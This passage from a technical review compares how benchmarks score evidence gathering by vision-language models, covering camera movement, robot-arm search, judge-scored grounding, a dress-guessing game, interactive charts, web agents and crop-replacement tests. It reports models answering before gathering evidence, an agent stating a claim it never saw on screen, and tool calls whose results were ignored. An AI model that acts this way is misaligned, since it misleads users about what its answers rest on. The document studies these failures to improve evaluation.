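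Each episode starts from a viewpoint that the annotators judged insufficient. To make sure that the model has to move, Sakamoto and colleagues also had GPT-5.1 try every question twice, once with no image and once from the starting view. A judge model scored the answers from 1 to 5, and the researchers removed anything that scored 3 or more on either attempt, which left 2,014 episodes. These are average scores on the 377 test episodes:

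| Condition | Average score (1–5) |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, no image | 1.82 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, starting view only | 2.14 |
| Random camera movements | 2.28 |
| GPT-5.1 choosing the movements | 2.42 |
| Gemini 3.0 Flash choosing the movements | 2.79 |
| People choosing the movements | 3.53 |
| GPT-5.1, given a view the annotators marked as sufficient | 3.60 |

GPT-5.1 wrote the final answer in all the model-controlled runs and in the random one, whichever model chose the movements, so the differences between those rows reflect where the camera ended up. By that measure, GPT-5.1 chose viewpoints only slightly better than random ones.

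Filtering questions with one model leaves some that another model can still answer from the starting view. On questions about an object's state, such as whether it is open or closed, Qwen3-VL-8B scored 2.82 from the starting view, and Gemini 3.0 Flash scored the same after moving around. An evaluator should rerun the starting-view condition for each new model, as with the no-tools condition for crops.

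E3VS-Bench also judges the evidence by the final view alone. This works for reading a label, which one good view can show, but works badly for counting objects that can't all be seen in one view. On those counting questions, the eight models scored between 1.60 and 2.04, compared with 2.00 for random movements and 3.59 for people. Even for single objects, the judge is imprecise. Its scores correlated only moderately with human scores (0.54), and it sometimes gave similar scores to final views that differed greatly from the one the annotators had chosen.

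### Moving things out of the way

Sometimes the evidence is under another object, where no camera position can reveal it. *MG-VQA* (Bhat, Uy and colleagues, 2026) piles up to 15 objects on a simulated table and gives the model a robot arm that can grasp and push. Its 600 questions are split evenly among four kinds: how many of an object there are, whether a named object is present, what lies beneath another object, and which of three labelled objects is the largest or smallest. At the start, at most 10% of the hidden object is visible in the first three kinds, and at least one label is covered in the fourth.

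The researchers ran eight models in three conditions. In the first, the model gets only the starting picture. In the second, it can also ask for a description of the scene and for outlines of the visible objects. In the third, it can use the arm as well.

| Model | Picture only | With perception tools | With the arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 37.0% | 42.5% | 83.0% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 42.2% | 40.3% | 69.3% |
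| Kimi K3 | 36.5% | 40.7% | 56.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 31.3% | 34.2% | 41.5% |
| Average of all eight | 36.2% | 37.6% | 56.8% |

A fixed strategy that ignores the picture, such as always answering "no" or "0", scores 32.7%. The perception tools score barely higher, which is good evidence that the questions require moving something.

Bhat and colleagues log every grasp and push but score only the answer. When the question is whether an object is present, a model has to point to the object to get credit for a "yes", but it can get credit for a "no" after a glance at the pile. With the arm, the models were right 82.8% of the time when the object was absent and 30.3% when it was present. Without the arm, they were right 77.8% and 7.3% of the time, respectively. A fairer rule would count a "no" as supported only if the model had moved everything large enough to hide the object.

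Models also tended to give up early. After a failed grasp, GLM 5.3 answered without trying the arm again in 46.3% of episodes and Claude Opus 4.8 in 23.6%, compared with 5.0% for GPT-6 Astra. Failed grasps can shift other objects, so GPT-6 Astra nearly always requested a new description of the scene before pushing anything. Hong and colleagues saw a similar pattern of early answers in their own simulator, where models settled on an answer early and confidently, however weak the evidence, while people looked for views that might prove them wrong.

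Urging models to search more had mixed results. When the researchers repeated the advice every turn, the number of episodes in which Kimi K3 used the arm rose from 371 to 527 out of 600, and its score rose from 56.7% to 66.0%. Claude Opus 4.8 also used the arm in more episodes, 305 instead of 225, but its score stayed at 41.5%. As with crops, the number of actions a model takes is a poor measure of how much it learns from them.

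### Having a model judge the evidence

Writing a separate rule for each type of task is slow, and it requires a scene in which every object has an ID. An easier option is to show the model's views to another model and ask whether those views support the answer.

Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Destination*, did this for EXPRESS-Bench, a set of 2,044 questions about reconstructed buildings that the model explores on foot. A judge model gives each answer a correctness score from 1 to 5 and a grounding score of 0, 0.5 or 1, based on the last picture the model saw. The result for one question is:

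correctness × grounding ÷ 5

A model that answers perfectly while facing an unrelated wall scores 5 × 0 ÷ 5 = 0. The researchers' exploration system, Fine-EQA, averaged 64.0% when they ignored grounding and 40.6% when they included it.

Without grounding, even the worst possible answer scores 20%, because the lowest mark is 1 out of 5. Plausible guesses also score well. Three language models that received only the question scored 57–59%, not far below Fine-EQA. In a later test, a newer model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, scored 53.8% from the question alone but 40.1% as a simple exploring agent, so exploring appeared to lower its score. With grounding included, the exploring agent's score dropped to 19.5%, which suggests that it often stopped in front of the wrong thing.

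The two scores also overlap, because a wrong answer can't get full marks for its evidence even when the model has found the right view. The grounding score is 1 only if the model describes the view accurately, and 0.5 if the view is relevant but the description is wrong. For example, a model that stops in front of a kettle with no lid and says that the lid is on gets a grounding score of 0.5.

*EviSeek* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by hiding the model's answer from the judge. The judge, GPT-5.5, receives the question, the correct answer and the pictures that the model had when it answered. It gives a support score of 1 if the pictures show everything decisive, 0.5 if they are relevant but leave something unresolved, and 0 if the decisive evidence is missing. For the lidless kettle, the support score would be 1 and the correctness score 0.

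The researchers tested an ordinary agent and their own, EviSeek, which lists the evidence it needs before it starts exploring and saves the views that provide it. Both ran on 3,436 questions from ESI-Bench. The last column counts each correct answer as 1, 0.5 or 0, according to its support:

| Model and agent | Correct | Correct, weighted by support |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, ordinary agent | 55.7% | 43.2% |
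| Gemini 3.1 Pro, EviSeek | 59.3% | 47.8% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B, ordinary agent | 45.6% | 31.9% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B, EviSeek | 52.7% | 38.7% |

The judge sees only the pictures attached to the final request, whereas ROAM-Bench counts every picture from the episode. This can make a large difference. On 77 questions about the order of actions, the ordinary Qwen agent was right 72.7% of the time, but its support-weighted score was only 15.6%. That agent keeps its current view and up to five earlier ones, so it had probably seen much of the evidence and then lost the pictures. EviSeek, which keeps the views it selects, scored 79.2% and 74.0% on the same two measures. An evaluator should count the whole episode to test whether the model ever looked at the evidence, or only the final request to test what it could still see when it answered.

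The judge also ignores text. After an attempt to stack two objects, the ESI-Bench software reports to the model in text whether the placement succeeded. A model that relies on this message can have good evidence for its answer and still get 0 for support, because none of its pictures shows the result.

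## Scoring evidence gathered by asking questions or operating a chart

If a kitchen contains two red kettles, zooming in can't show which one the user means, so the model has to ask. The exact value of a bar in an online chart may appear only when the model moves the cursor over the bar. The missing evidence is the user's reply in the first case and the changed display in the second, so the inspection record has to include both that evidence and the question or action that produced it.

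### Finding one dress among many

Wang and Mahjoubfar (2026), in *AMIGO*, test this with a guessing game. An episode runs as follows:

1. The model receives a gallery of similar dresses. One of them is the target, and only a simulated user (another vision-language model) knows which.
2. Once the whole gallery has arrived, the model asks one yes/no question per turn about one visible feature of the target, such as whether it has a wrap-style front.
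3. The simulated user looks at the target and replies "yes", "no" or "unsure".
4. If the question breaks a rule, the reply is "skip". The model learns nothing and loses the turn.
5. The model names a dress. It may ask at most 20 questions, and an episode that reaches the limit without a guess counts as wrong.

The rules forbid questions about easy features, including colour, pattern, sleeve length and dress length. The model also can't go through the values of one feature (V-neck, then square neck, then round neck) or ask about a dress by its gallery number. A separate language model enforces the rules, and human checkers mostly agreed with both the enforcing model and the simulated user.

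The model has every picture from the start but lacks information about the user's choice. How much it learns from each turn depends on the question it asks. If 18 dresses remain, a question that splits them evenly leaves nine, while a question about a feature that only one of them has will usually get a "no" and leave 17.

### Checking the guess against the replies

A correct guess counts as verified only if the replies single out the target. To check this, the evaluation software puts each valid question, in three wordings, to the same model that played the game, once for every dress still in contention. It then compares the model's three answers with the simulated user's reply:

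- If all three answers agree with each other but contradict the reply, the rule eliminates the dress.
- If all three match the reply, the dress stays and gains 1 point.
- If the answers are a mix of "yes" and "no", the dress stays and gains 2/3 of a point when two match the reply, or 1/3 when only one does.
- If any of the three is "unsure", the dress stays and gains half a point.

The episode passes if the target finishes with a higher score than every other remaining dress. A tie is a fail.

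Here is a small example with four dresses and two questions, in which dress B is the target and the model correctly guesses B:

| Dress | Wrap-style front? (user's reply: yes) | Ruffled hem? (user's reply: no) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes, yes, yes | Yes, yes, yes | Eliminated by the second question |
| B (target) | Yes, yes, yes | No, no, no | 1 + 1 = 2 |
| C | No, no, no | Not needed | Eliminated by the first question |
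| D | Yes, yes, no | No, no, no | 2/3 + 1 = 1.67 |

B has the highest score, so the episode passes. But D was still a possible answer and scored lower only because of a single "no". If the model had answered "yes" to all three wordings about D's front, B and D would have tied and the same correct guess would have failed. The check is also looser than the model's instructions, which are not to guess until only one dress fits.

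In longer episodes, the rule might cut the gallery to one dress or none before the last question. If that happens, it restores the previous set and uses the remaining questions only to add points, so that an early question can't decide the result alone.

Taken literally, the published formula mishandles replies of "unsure". It eliminates every dress about which the model gave three matching "yes" or "no" answers, because those answers differ from "unsure", so a reply that carries no information would remove most of the gallery. The software may treat this case separately, but anyone reusing the rule should make sure that it does.

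### Results at two levels of similarity

Wang and Mahjoubfar set the difficulty with a similarity threshold. At 0.4, every other dress in the gallery shares at least 40% of the target's labelled features, and galleries average 18 dresses. At 0.8, the others share at least 80%, and galleries average only seven because few dresses are that similar. These are the results for the five open models in the main experiment:

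| Model | Correct at 0.4 | Correct and verified at 0.4 | Correct at 0.8 | Correct and verified at 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma4-31B | 41.9% | 27.9% | 25.0% | 9.8% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 15.8% | 8.8% | 12.7% | 5.6% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 12.7% | 10.8% | 10.2% | 2.9% |
| Gemma4-12B | 7.5% | 4.9% | 7.8% | 2.7% |
| Step3-VL-10B | 7.4% | 2.7% | 19.0% | 7.6% |
| Picking a dress at random | 6.1% | – | 14.5% | – |

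At 0.4, Gemma4-31B was right on 41.9% of galleries, far above chance. Its answer was correct and verified on 27.9% of galleries, and correct but unverified on 14.0%. The paper calls the unverified ones "random-guess correct", but most can't have been random. Picking at random in every episode without a verified answer would have produced correct answers in only about 4.4% of all episodes (72.1% × 6.1%). More likely, the model had narrowed the gallery to a few dresses and then picked one.

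At 0.8, the same model was right on 25.0% of galleries, with verified answers on 9.8% and unverified answers on 15.1%. Picking at random in all the other episodes would give a correct answer in about 13.1% of episodes (90.2% × 14.5%), so luck could explain most of the unverified correct answers. An evaluator who saw only the overall accuracy might miss that the verified share of correct answers had fallen from two thirds to two fifths.

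Step3-VL-10B barely improves relative to chance. Its score rises from 7.4% to 19.0%, but chance also rises, from 6.1% to 14.5%.

Finding one dress among seven is harder than finding one among 18, largely because of the threshold. At 0.8, a question about a randomly chosen feature of the target rules out at most a fifth of the other dresses on average, because the rest share that feature. At 0.4, it can rule out up to three fifths. A model can do better by asking about features that divide the gallery, but it has to notice small differences between the dresses to find those features.

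### When the model misreads the dresses

The verification rule's main limit is that the model under test supplies the judgements. Wang and Mahjoubfar chose this so that the check would follow the model's own reasoning, and they warn that a pass isn't independent proof that the model saw the dresses correctly.

Suppose that in the same example the model, when asked about B on its own, answers three times that B has no wrap-style front. The rule then eliminates B, the target, after the first question, so the episode can no longer pass. The two questions were still good, and someone who saw the pictures correctly would have found B from the replies. The model may even have guessed B correctly, because it can judge a dress differently when it sees the whole gallery than when it sees one picture.

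The chance that such a misreading eliminates the target grows with each question. Gemma4-31B's correct episodes at 0.4 took about six turns. If a model firmly disagreed with the simulated user about the target on 5% of questions, the rule would eliminate the target in about 26% of six-question episodes (1 − 0.95⁶), ignoring cases where the rule restores the previous set.

The rule can also make the opposite error and pass an episode that should fail. Suppose D has a wrap-style front and a plain hem, as B does. The two replies then fit both dresses and can't justify choosing B. But if the model wrongly describes D as having no wrap-style front, the rule eliminates D and the episode passes.

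An evaluator could distinguish poor questions from misread images by repeating the check with human labels or a stronger model's answers. If the replies single out the target by those labels but not by the model's own, the questions were good and the model misread the dresses. If the replies don't single out the target by either set, the model guessed before it had enough evidence.

Running the check on wrong guesses would also help. AMIGO puts them all in one category, so it doesn't distinguish a model that asked the right questions but named the wrong dress (a supported wrong answer) from one that barely asked anything.

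### Guessing too early or never

When a model reads a small label, the evidence is usually in one place, and the model can stop once the label is legible. In AMIGO, the model has to keep track of which dresses still fit the replies, because no single reply shows that it can stop. The results include both stopping too early and stopping too late.

At a threshold of 0.3, where galleries average 26 dresses, Qwen3-VL-235B's wrong episodes averaged 3.6 turns, compared with 9.6 for its verified episodes. About half the turns in the wrong episodes were invalid questions, leaving roughly two useful replies. Two yes/no replies can divide 26 dresses into at most four groups, so about six dresses would typically still fit the replies. Even with perfect questions, the model would need five replies to guarantee that only one dress remained.

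By contrast, Qwen3.5-397B at 0.8 used up all 20 questions without naming a dress in 54.8% of episodes, although the galleries averaged only seven dresses. In one episode at 0.6, also with seven dresses, the answers showed that the target had a smocked bodice, a side slit and a fitted waist, but the model wasted ten turns on questions that broke the rules and never guessed.

If Qwen3.5-397B had picked at random in each of those unfinished episodes at 0.8, its accuracy would have risen by about eight points from 10.2%. Guessing isn't necessarily better, though, because the instructions tell the model to keep asking until one dress is left, and a user may prefer no answer to a wrong one. The main score counts a missing answer the same as a wrong one, so evaluators should report the share of episodes without a guess next to the accuracy, as Wang and Mahjoubfar do.

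The number of turns is not enough to judge whether a model stopped at the right time. At 0.4, Gemma4-31B averaged 6.0 turns whether or not its correct guess was verified. A better measure would be how many dresses still fitted the replies when the model guessed. The software already tracks this number, but relies on the model's own perception to do so. The model stopped too early if several dresses still fitted, and could probably have stopped sooner if only one had fitted for the last five questions.

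More reasoning didn't help Gemma4-31B at a threshold of 0.8, the only one at which the researchers tried it. The model took 7.8 turns instead of 6.9 and was right on 22.4% of galleries instead of 25.0%, a difference small enough to be chance.

### Evidence that a chart shows only when operated

On an interactive chart, the model must choose actions rather than questions. *ChartAct* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tests this with 1,440 questions about 673 interactive charts collected from eight websites. The model receives a screenshot and can move the mouse, click or scroll. After each action it receives a new screenshot, and it eventually submits an answer.

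The charts hide evidence in two main ways. Some of it appears only after an action, such as a value that pops up when the cursor is over a point, or a data series that the user switches on in the legend. Other evidence is spread across several states of the chart. To find which job has the lowest salary in a box plot, for example, the model may have to hover over one box after another and remember each value.

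GPT-5 drafted six questions for each chart. Human reviewers then removed or rewrote questions that could be answered from the first view, and questions whose answers were only in the page's code and couldn't be revealed by clicking. As with crops, an evaluator should still test each new model on the first view alone.

Every question appears twice, once with the chart on its own and once with the chart inside a dashboard full of other panels. These are the results for five of the 11 models:

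| Model | Chart on its own | Chart in a dashboard |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 85.3% | 83.7% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 75.3% | 56.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 65.0% | 51.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 61.0% | 31.0% |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 54.7% | 23.8% |

The researchers tested Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on a separate sample of 300 questions for each setting, so the drops for those three are approximate. Kimi K2.5 and Qwen3.6-Plus answered the full set of questions in both settings and did much worse in the dashboard, even though the charts and questions were the same.

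Some dashboard errors come from inspecting the wrong thing. In one case, a model correctly read the values for the bars labelled A0 when the chart was on its own. In the dashboard, it hovered over A1 and reported A1's values instead.

Other models answered before operating the chart at all. One pie chart displayed "Oxygen 52.6%", but the question asked for the underlying value, 4500, which appeared only on hovering. Most models gave the percentage. A user would find this stopping error hard to notice, because the chart showed a plausible number and nothing on the screen suggested that another was missing.

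ChartAct scores only the final answer, and Huang and colleagues acknowledge that this doesn't fully measure the quality of the steps before it. In the box-plot example, Claude Opus 4.7 hovered over several boxes, compared their low values and correctly chose the machine-learning engineer, at 11,500. A model that happened to hover over that box early and then stopped would get the same score. An evaluator could prevent this by logging every value that pops up and requiring a value for each box being compared.

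The log also has to record where the chart came from. In *Beyond Pixels* (2026), the model recreates a chart from a picture and then answers questions using its own interactive copy. It did best when it could both operate the copy and read the copy's specification. But hovering over a bar in the copy returns a number that the model estimated from the picture. This can help the model organise what it has already seen, but it can't reveal anything new. In a log of actions, hovering over the copy would look the same as hovering over the original chart.

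Even a complete log can't show that the model read the chart correctly. In *When Charts Deceive Web Agents* (2026), thirteen agents completed 77.4% of web tasks with a normal dashboard chart and 43.2% when the researchers replaced only that chart with a misleading version.

### Scoring what appeared on the screen

*EVIDENT* (Nam, Cho et al., 2026) scores both the evidence and the answer for 220 tasks on live English and Korean websites. For each task, annotators listed the facts required as evidence. For a request about a protection plan, these might be the plan's name, price, accident cover and warranty terms. The list doesn't prescribe pages or clicks, so an agent can take any route.

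A judge model first writes down what each screenshot showed, then uses these notes to check three things: whether the answer seems to complete the task, whether the required facts appeared on screen, and whether the screenshots support the answer's main claims. Each column in this table counts only the tasks that also passed the previous check:

| Agent | Answer seems to complete the task | Required facts seen | Main claims supported |
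|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 183 of 220 | 155 | 107 |
| Claude | 167 of 220 | 103 | 70 |
| GPT | 134 of 220 | 109 | 77 |

Claude's agent beats GPT's by 33 tasks in the first column but falls behind once the required facts have to appear on screen. In 64 of the 167 tasks where Claude's agent looked successful, it answered without having seen everything it needed. Gemini's agent more often saw the required facts but claimed more than they showed, as it did in 48 tasks. Looking at more pages might have fixed the problem with Claude's agent, but probably not the one with Gemini's.

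One agent was asked what information the health website WebMD had on burnout. It searched the site and got pages on related topics such as "Diabetes Burnout". It then reported that WebMD recognises burnout as a real medical condition, although that statement had never appeared on its screen.

Longer episodes did not consistently produce better-supported answers. On the Korean tasks, Gemini's agent averaged 18.9 steps when its answer seemed to complete the task and 15.9 when the answer also passed both evidence checks. This doesn't show that stopping sooner helps, because easier tasks may need fewer steps and have answers that are easier to support. Nam and colleagues' lists of required facts are more useful than a step count for judging whether an agent stopped too soon, because an evaluator can check which facts were still missing when the agent answered.

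## Testing whether the inspected evidence changed the answer

An inspection record can show that a model received a sharp view of the kettle's rim, but not that the view changed its answer. The model may have settled on that answer beforehand.

An evaluator can use observation replacement to test whether the inspected crops changed the answer. The model still decides when and where to zoom, but the tool returns an uninformative image instead of the requested crop. If the model answers just as well, it didn't need the crops.

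### Returning black crops

*VisualNeedle* ran its nine models once with every crop replaced by a black image of the same size. On the paper's own questions, which few models can answer from one look, Gemini 3.1 Pro's accuracy fell from 56.0% to 12.0% and GPT-5.4's from 31.2% to 8.3%.

Black crops may do harm beyond withholding evidence. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 16.3% with no crop tool, four points higher than with black crops, and seven of the other eight models also scored slightly higher without the tool than with black crops. About 40 of the 44 points Gemini lost with black crops therefore match what the tool had added, and the other four may be harm done by the black images. Because the loss is so close to the original gain, the result is good evidence that Gemini 3.1 Pro used its crops.

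The researchers also tried less drastic replacements with two models:

| What the crop tool returned | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| The requested crop | 31.2% | 56.0% |
| The requested crop as a coarse mosaic | 12.7% | 17.3% |
| The requested crop, heavily blurred | 11.3% | 14.0% |
| A random region without the target | 10.3% | 13.3% |
| A black image | 8.3% | 12.0% |
| No tool available | 14.3% | 16.3% |

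A blurred crop still shows roughly what is there, but the models did no better with one than with no tool, so they needed the fine detail.

V\*Bench, where the first view is usually enough, gave a very different result. All nine models still scored between 75.9% and 87.4% with black crops, compared with 91.6–97.4% with real crops and 32–46% with only the question. If a model zooms in on the right object in V\*Bench and answers correctly, the crop probably didn't change the answer.

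The results on HR-Bench are harder to interpret. With black crops, Gemini 3 Flash's score barely changed, from 86.0% to 84.0%, but Qwen3-VL-235B's fell from 84.0% to 35.0%, below the 39.5% it scored without an image. Kimi K2.5 and Qwen3.5-Plus also scored lower with the photo and black crops than with no photo. Missing detail can't explain scores that low, because these models still had the whole photo. The black crops themselves must have disrupted the models, so the drops don't measure how much they relied on real crops.

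### Three routes from the image to the answer

Wang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Visual Tool-Use*, tried to separate the effect of a crop from the effect of asking for one. They drew a causal graph, a diagram in which arrows show what can influence what. It has three routes from the image and question to the answer:

- **Direct:** the model answers from the whole image.
- **Through the returned image:** the model requests a crop, and what the crop shows influences the answer.
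- **Through the request alone:** the act of zooming influences the answer, whatever the crop shows. For example, a model that has just asked to zoom in on "the rubber glove" may become more confident that the glove is rubber.

A model uses a crop only if the returned image affects its answer. Requesting the crop can also affect the answer, so the researchers made three comparisons to isolate the image's effect. Running the model with and without the tool measures the tool's total effect, including that of the request. Replacing every crop during an episode measures the total effect of bad crops, including how the model reacts to them. Replacing a single crop while holding everything before it fixed comes closest to measuring that crop's contribution.

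They tested six open models on five benchmarks. For the main replacement, they returned a random region of the same photo, in the same shape as the requested crop. These are the results on V\*Bench, with a limit of 12 calls per episode:

| Model | No tool | Real crops | Random crops | Calls per question, real → random | Episodes with random crops that hit the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepEyes | 83.3% | 83.3% | 83.8% | 1.0 → 1.0 | 0% |
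| Thyme | 80.2% | 83.2% | 82.2% | 0.1 → 0.1 | 0% |
| Pixel Reasoner | 81.2% | 84.8% | 82.7% | 0.9 → 0.9 | 0% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 82.0% | 86.4% | 38.2% | 1.1 → 6.5 | 50.3% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 84.2% | 91.1% | 30.4% | 1.1 → 6.5 | 59.2% |
| Mini-o3 | 82.3% | 87.8% | 23.6% | 2.1 → 9.1 | 84.8% |

DeepEyes got one more question right with random crops than with real ones. It scored the same without the tool, so its zooms seem to have added nothing on this test.

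Thyme's row looks similar but is much weaker evidence. Thyme made about one call for every ten questions, so the replacement left most of its episodes unchanged. An evaluator should report the effect on episodes that contain a call as well as on the whole benchmark.

How much a model relies on its crops also depends on the questions. Random crops lowered Pixel Reasoner's score by 2.1 points on V\*Bench but by 15.1 on MME-RealWorld-Lite, where the tool had added 10.0. A small effect on one benchmark therefore does not show that a model ignores its crops in general.

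*On the Faithfulness of Visual Thinking* reports an earlier experiment on two of these models. The researchers kept each model's original written reasoning but replaced its crops with regions that barely overlapped them. On V\*Bench, this lowered DeepEyes' accuracy by 1.0 point and Pixel Reasoner's by 1.6. When they instead kept the crops and planted mistakes in the reasoning, accuracy fell by 13.1 and 8.2 points, respectively.

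Keeping the original reasoning can make a crop look less important than it was. If a model wrote "the glove is blue" after seeing the real crop, that sentence still contains the evidence after the crop is gone. Wang and colleagues avoided this by replacing the crops while the model was running, so that it reasoned from the wrong images. DeepEyes showed almost no effect under either method, which makes the finding about that model more convincing.

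### Why Mini-o3's collapse overstates its use of crops

With random crops, Mini-o3's accuracy fell 64.2 points, from 87.8% to 23.6%. It scores 82.3% with no tool, so real crops add only 5.5 points. If random crops had only withheld the evidence, its accuracy should have fallen to about 82%. The 64.2-point drop therefore doesn't show that Mini-o3 depends on its crops far more than DeepEyes does.

Instead, Mini-o3 detected that the crops were wrong and kept requesting new ones. It hit the call limit in 84.8% of episodes, and an episode that ends without an answer counts as wrong. DeepEyes answered after a single call, whatever the crop showed. Mini-o3 did better in one sense, since it checked the crops, but it didn't reliably stop and answer.

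To measure the effect of the limit, Wang and colleagues reran the test and told the model at the limit that it had no more calls and must answer. They also tried replacing crops with random coloured noise or a black image, without forcing an answer:

| Model | No tool | Random crops | Random crops, forced answer | Noise | Black |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mini-o3 | 82.3% | 23.6% | 36.6% | 20.4% | 13.6% |
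| Qwen3-VL-8B | 84.2% | 30.4% | 73.0% | 28.8% | 61.8% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 82.0% | 38.2% | 69.6% | 48.7% | 53.9% |

Forcing an answer recovered most of the loss for the two Qwen models, but all three models remained well below their scores with real crops. The researchers take this as a sign that useful evidence was lost, but accept that other reactions may have contributed. Those other reactions probably account for most of the remaining gap, because the whole photo was still available and Mini-o3 can score 82.3% from that alone. When forced to answer after many wrong crops, it scored 36.6%, which is within the range that the nine *VisualNeedle* models scored on V\*Bench with no image. The long run of irrelevant pictures seems to have made it worse at reading the original photo.

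With black images, Qwen3-VL-8B hit the limit in 26.2% of episodes, less than half as often as with random crops. In one example about the material of a glove, it apologised for a technical problem, went back to the original photo and correctly chose rubber. The model tries again after a random crop because the crop looks like a legitimate result that missed the target, whereas a black image looks like a tool failure.

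DeepEyes scored 82.9–83.8% across the three replacements. When it was asked about the same glove and given pure noise, it wrote that the glove "is indeed made of a flexible material" and described it as blue and smooth. It correctly answered that the glove was rubber.

An evaluator who replaces crops should therefore also run the model without the tool and report how often it reached the limit. A loss about as large as the tool's original gain, as with Gemini 3.1 Pro, mostly reflects missing evidence, while a loss more than ten times that gain, as with Mini-o3, mostly reflects the model's reaction to a faulty tool.

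### Measuring what a single crop contributed

Replacing one crop avoids most of these reactions, because the evaluator measures the effect at once instead of letting the episode continue. Wang and colleagues paused each episode at a call and inserted the marker that normally opens the final answer. They then read off the probability that the model would choose each option. From these probabilities they calculated a margin:

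margin = probability of the correct option − probability of the strongest wrong option

The margin is 1 if the model is certain of the correct answer and −1 if it is certain of a wrong one. The researchers measured it before the call, after the real crop, and after a random crop from the same photo, averaging over three random crops. Visual Evidence Gain is the difference between the two changes:

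Visual Evidence Gain = (margin after real crop − margin before) − (margin after random crop − margin before)

Suppose the margin is 0.10 before the call, 0.60 after the real crop and 0.45 after a random crop. The real crop raised the margin by 0.50 and the random crop raised it by 0.35, so the gain is 0.50 − 0.35 = 0.15. Someone who saw only the rise from 0.10 to 0.60 would credit the real crop with 0.50, more than three times what it contributed.

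These are the averages for three models on V\*Bench:

| | DeepEyes | Mini-o3 | Qwen3-VL-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in margin after the real crop | 0.412 | 0.113 | 0.200 |
| Change in margin after a random crop | 0.359 | 0.051 | 0.001 |
| Visual Evidence Gain | 0.053 | 0.063 | 0.198 |
| Calls with almost no effect (within 0.01 of zero) | 81% | 29% | 56% |
| Calls with a large effect (more than 0.1 either way) | 13% | 34% | 29% |

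DeepEyes became much more confident in the correct answer after zooming, but 87% of that increase also occurred with a random crop. For Qwen3-VL-8B, a random crop had no effect on average.

The average gains of DeepEyes and Mini-o3 are almost equal, but most of DeepEyes' crops had no effect. Mini-o3's crops often had large effects, but some were negative and partly cancelled out the positive ones. Mini-o3's gain averaged 0.104 on the first call but only 0.011 from the fourth call onwards, where about a fifth of the crops lowered the margin by more than 0.05 compared with a random crop. Evaluators should therefore report the spread of the gains as well as their average.

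A crop can also make an answer worse. In the episodes that Qwen3-VL-8B got wrong, the average gain was −0.20, so the crops it chose pushed it further from the correct option than random ones did. The model was using the crops, but it had either chosen the wrong region or misread the right one.

Calculating Visual Evidence Gain requires access to the model's token probabilities, which many commercial models don't provide. Replacing crops requires only control of the tool, so *VisualNeedle* could test GPT-5.4 and Gemini this way. When token probabilities are unavailable, an evaluator could approximate the gain by sampling many answers after the real crop and many after a random one, then comparing the accuracy of the two sets.

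### When the model was already sure

A model can use the crop and still show a gain near zero. If the margin was already 0.97 before the call, even a perfect crop could add only 0.03. Wang and colleagues call a model saturated when its margin exceeds 0.95.

Saturation explains most of Qwen3-VL-8B's ineffective crop calls. The model was already saturated before 64% of its calls, and those calls had an average gain of about zero. The remaining calls had an average gain of 0.55, so the model uses crops well when it isn't already saturated.

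The same explanation doesn't work for DeepEyes, which was saturated before only 37% of its calls. Of its other calls, 73.5% still had almost no effect.

Because the margin compares the correct option with the wrong ones, a model that is very confident in a wrong answer has a margin near −1 and doesn't count as saturated. If a crop doesn't change that answer, the measure can't show whether the model used the crop or not.

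Comparison with a random crop also can't show whether contrary evidence would have changed a confident model's answer. Suppose a model assigns 99% probability to the red kettle having its lid and zooms in to check. Neither a crop of the lid nor a crop of the wall would change that probability much, so the gain is near zero. The check may still have been worthwhile, because the model might have changed its answer if the crop had shown a bare opening. To test this, an evaluator could return an edited crop of the same kettle without its lid. If the model still answers "yes", it either ignored the crop or gave more weight to the first view.

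### Four groups of episodes

Wang and colleagues used these measurements to sort the V\*Bench episodes of four models into groups:

| Group | Rule | DeepEyes | Qwen3-VL-4B | Qwen3-VL-8B | Mini-o3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No call | The model never zoomed | 19.4% | 13.1% | 5.2% | 10.5% |
| Calling without looking | The model was saturated before its first call, or no crop had a gain of at least 0.01 | 72.8% | 58.6% | 70.7% | 34.6% |
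| Looking without planning | A crop helped, but the model kept zooming after it was saturated or hit the call limit | 0.0% | 4.2% | 3.1% | 9.9% |
| Calibrated | A crop helped, and the model stopped in time | 7.9% | 24.1% | 20.9% | 45.0% |

(The figure of 19.4% for DeepEyes is hard to reconcile with the average of 1.0 calls per question in the same study, since DeepEyes almost never made more than one.)

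"Calling without looking" is a misleading name for some of these episodes because it covers both models that ignored their crops and models that already had high confidence in their answers. These cases need different remedies. A model that is already confident could skip the call to save time, while one that ignores its crops may give wrong answers on harder questions.

The grouping has some independent support. In about 58% of the episodes classed as calling without looking, the model had written its final answer before it zoomed, compared with about 28% in the calibrated group.

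The researchers conclude that the accuracy gained from the tool comes mostly from the calibrated minority of episodes. This is clearest for Qwen3-VL-8B. Its calibrated episodes, about a fifth of the total, raised its accuracy by 7.6 points, while the other groups together lowered it by 0.7. On HR-Bench, a tenth of its episodes contributed 4.4 of the 5.0 points gained.

Mini-o3's gain is much less concentrated in calibrated episodes. They contributed 3.3 of its 5.5 points but make up 45% of its episodes. The tool raised accuracy by 7.3 points in calibrated episodes, by 5.9 in those with poor planning, and by 5.5 in those where the crops supposedly made no difference. The researchers attribute gains in that last group to comparing separate runs, whose answers can differ by chance.

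The conclusion is also less surprising because an episode counts as calibrated only if at least one crop moved the model towards the correct answer. A model that makes more calls also has more chances to pass the 0.01 threshold by luck. The shares are useful for comparing how models behave, but they are weaker evidence about where the accuracy comes from.

### Does rewarding only the final answer cause this?

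Wang and colleagues suspect that reinforcement learning is the cause. In this kind of training, the model attempts a question several times, and the rewarded attempts become more likely. If the reward depends only on the final answer, a model that read the crop and a model that ignored it get the same reward whenever both are right, and extra calls don't reduce it. The researchers present this as a hypothesis because testing it would require training runs that differ only in the reward.

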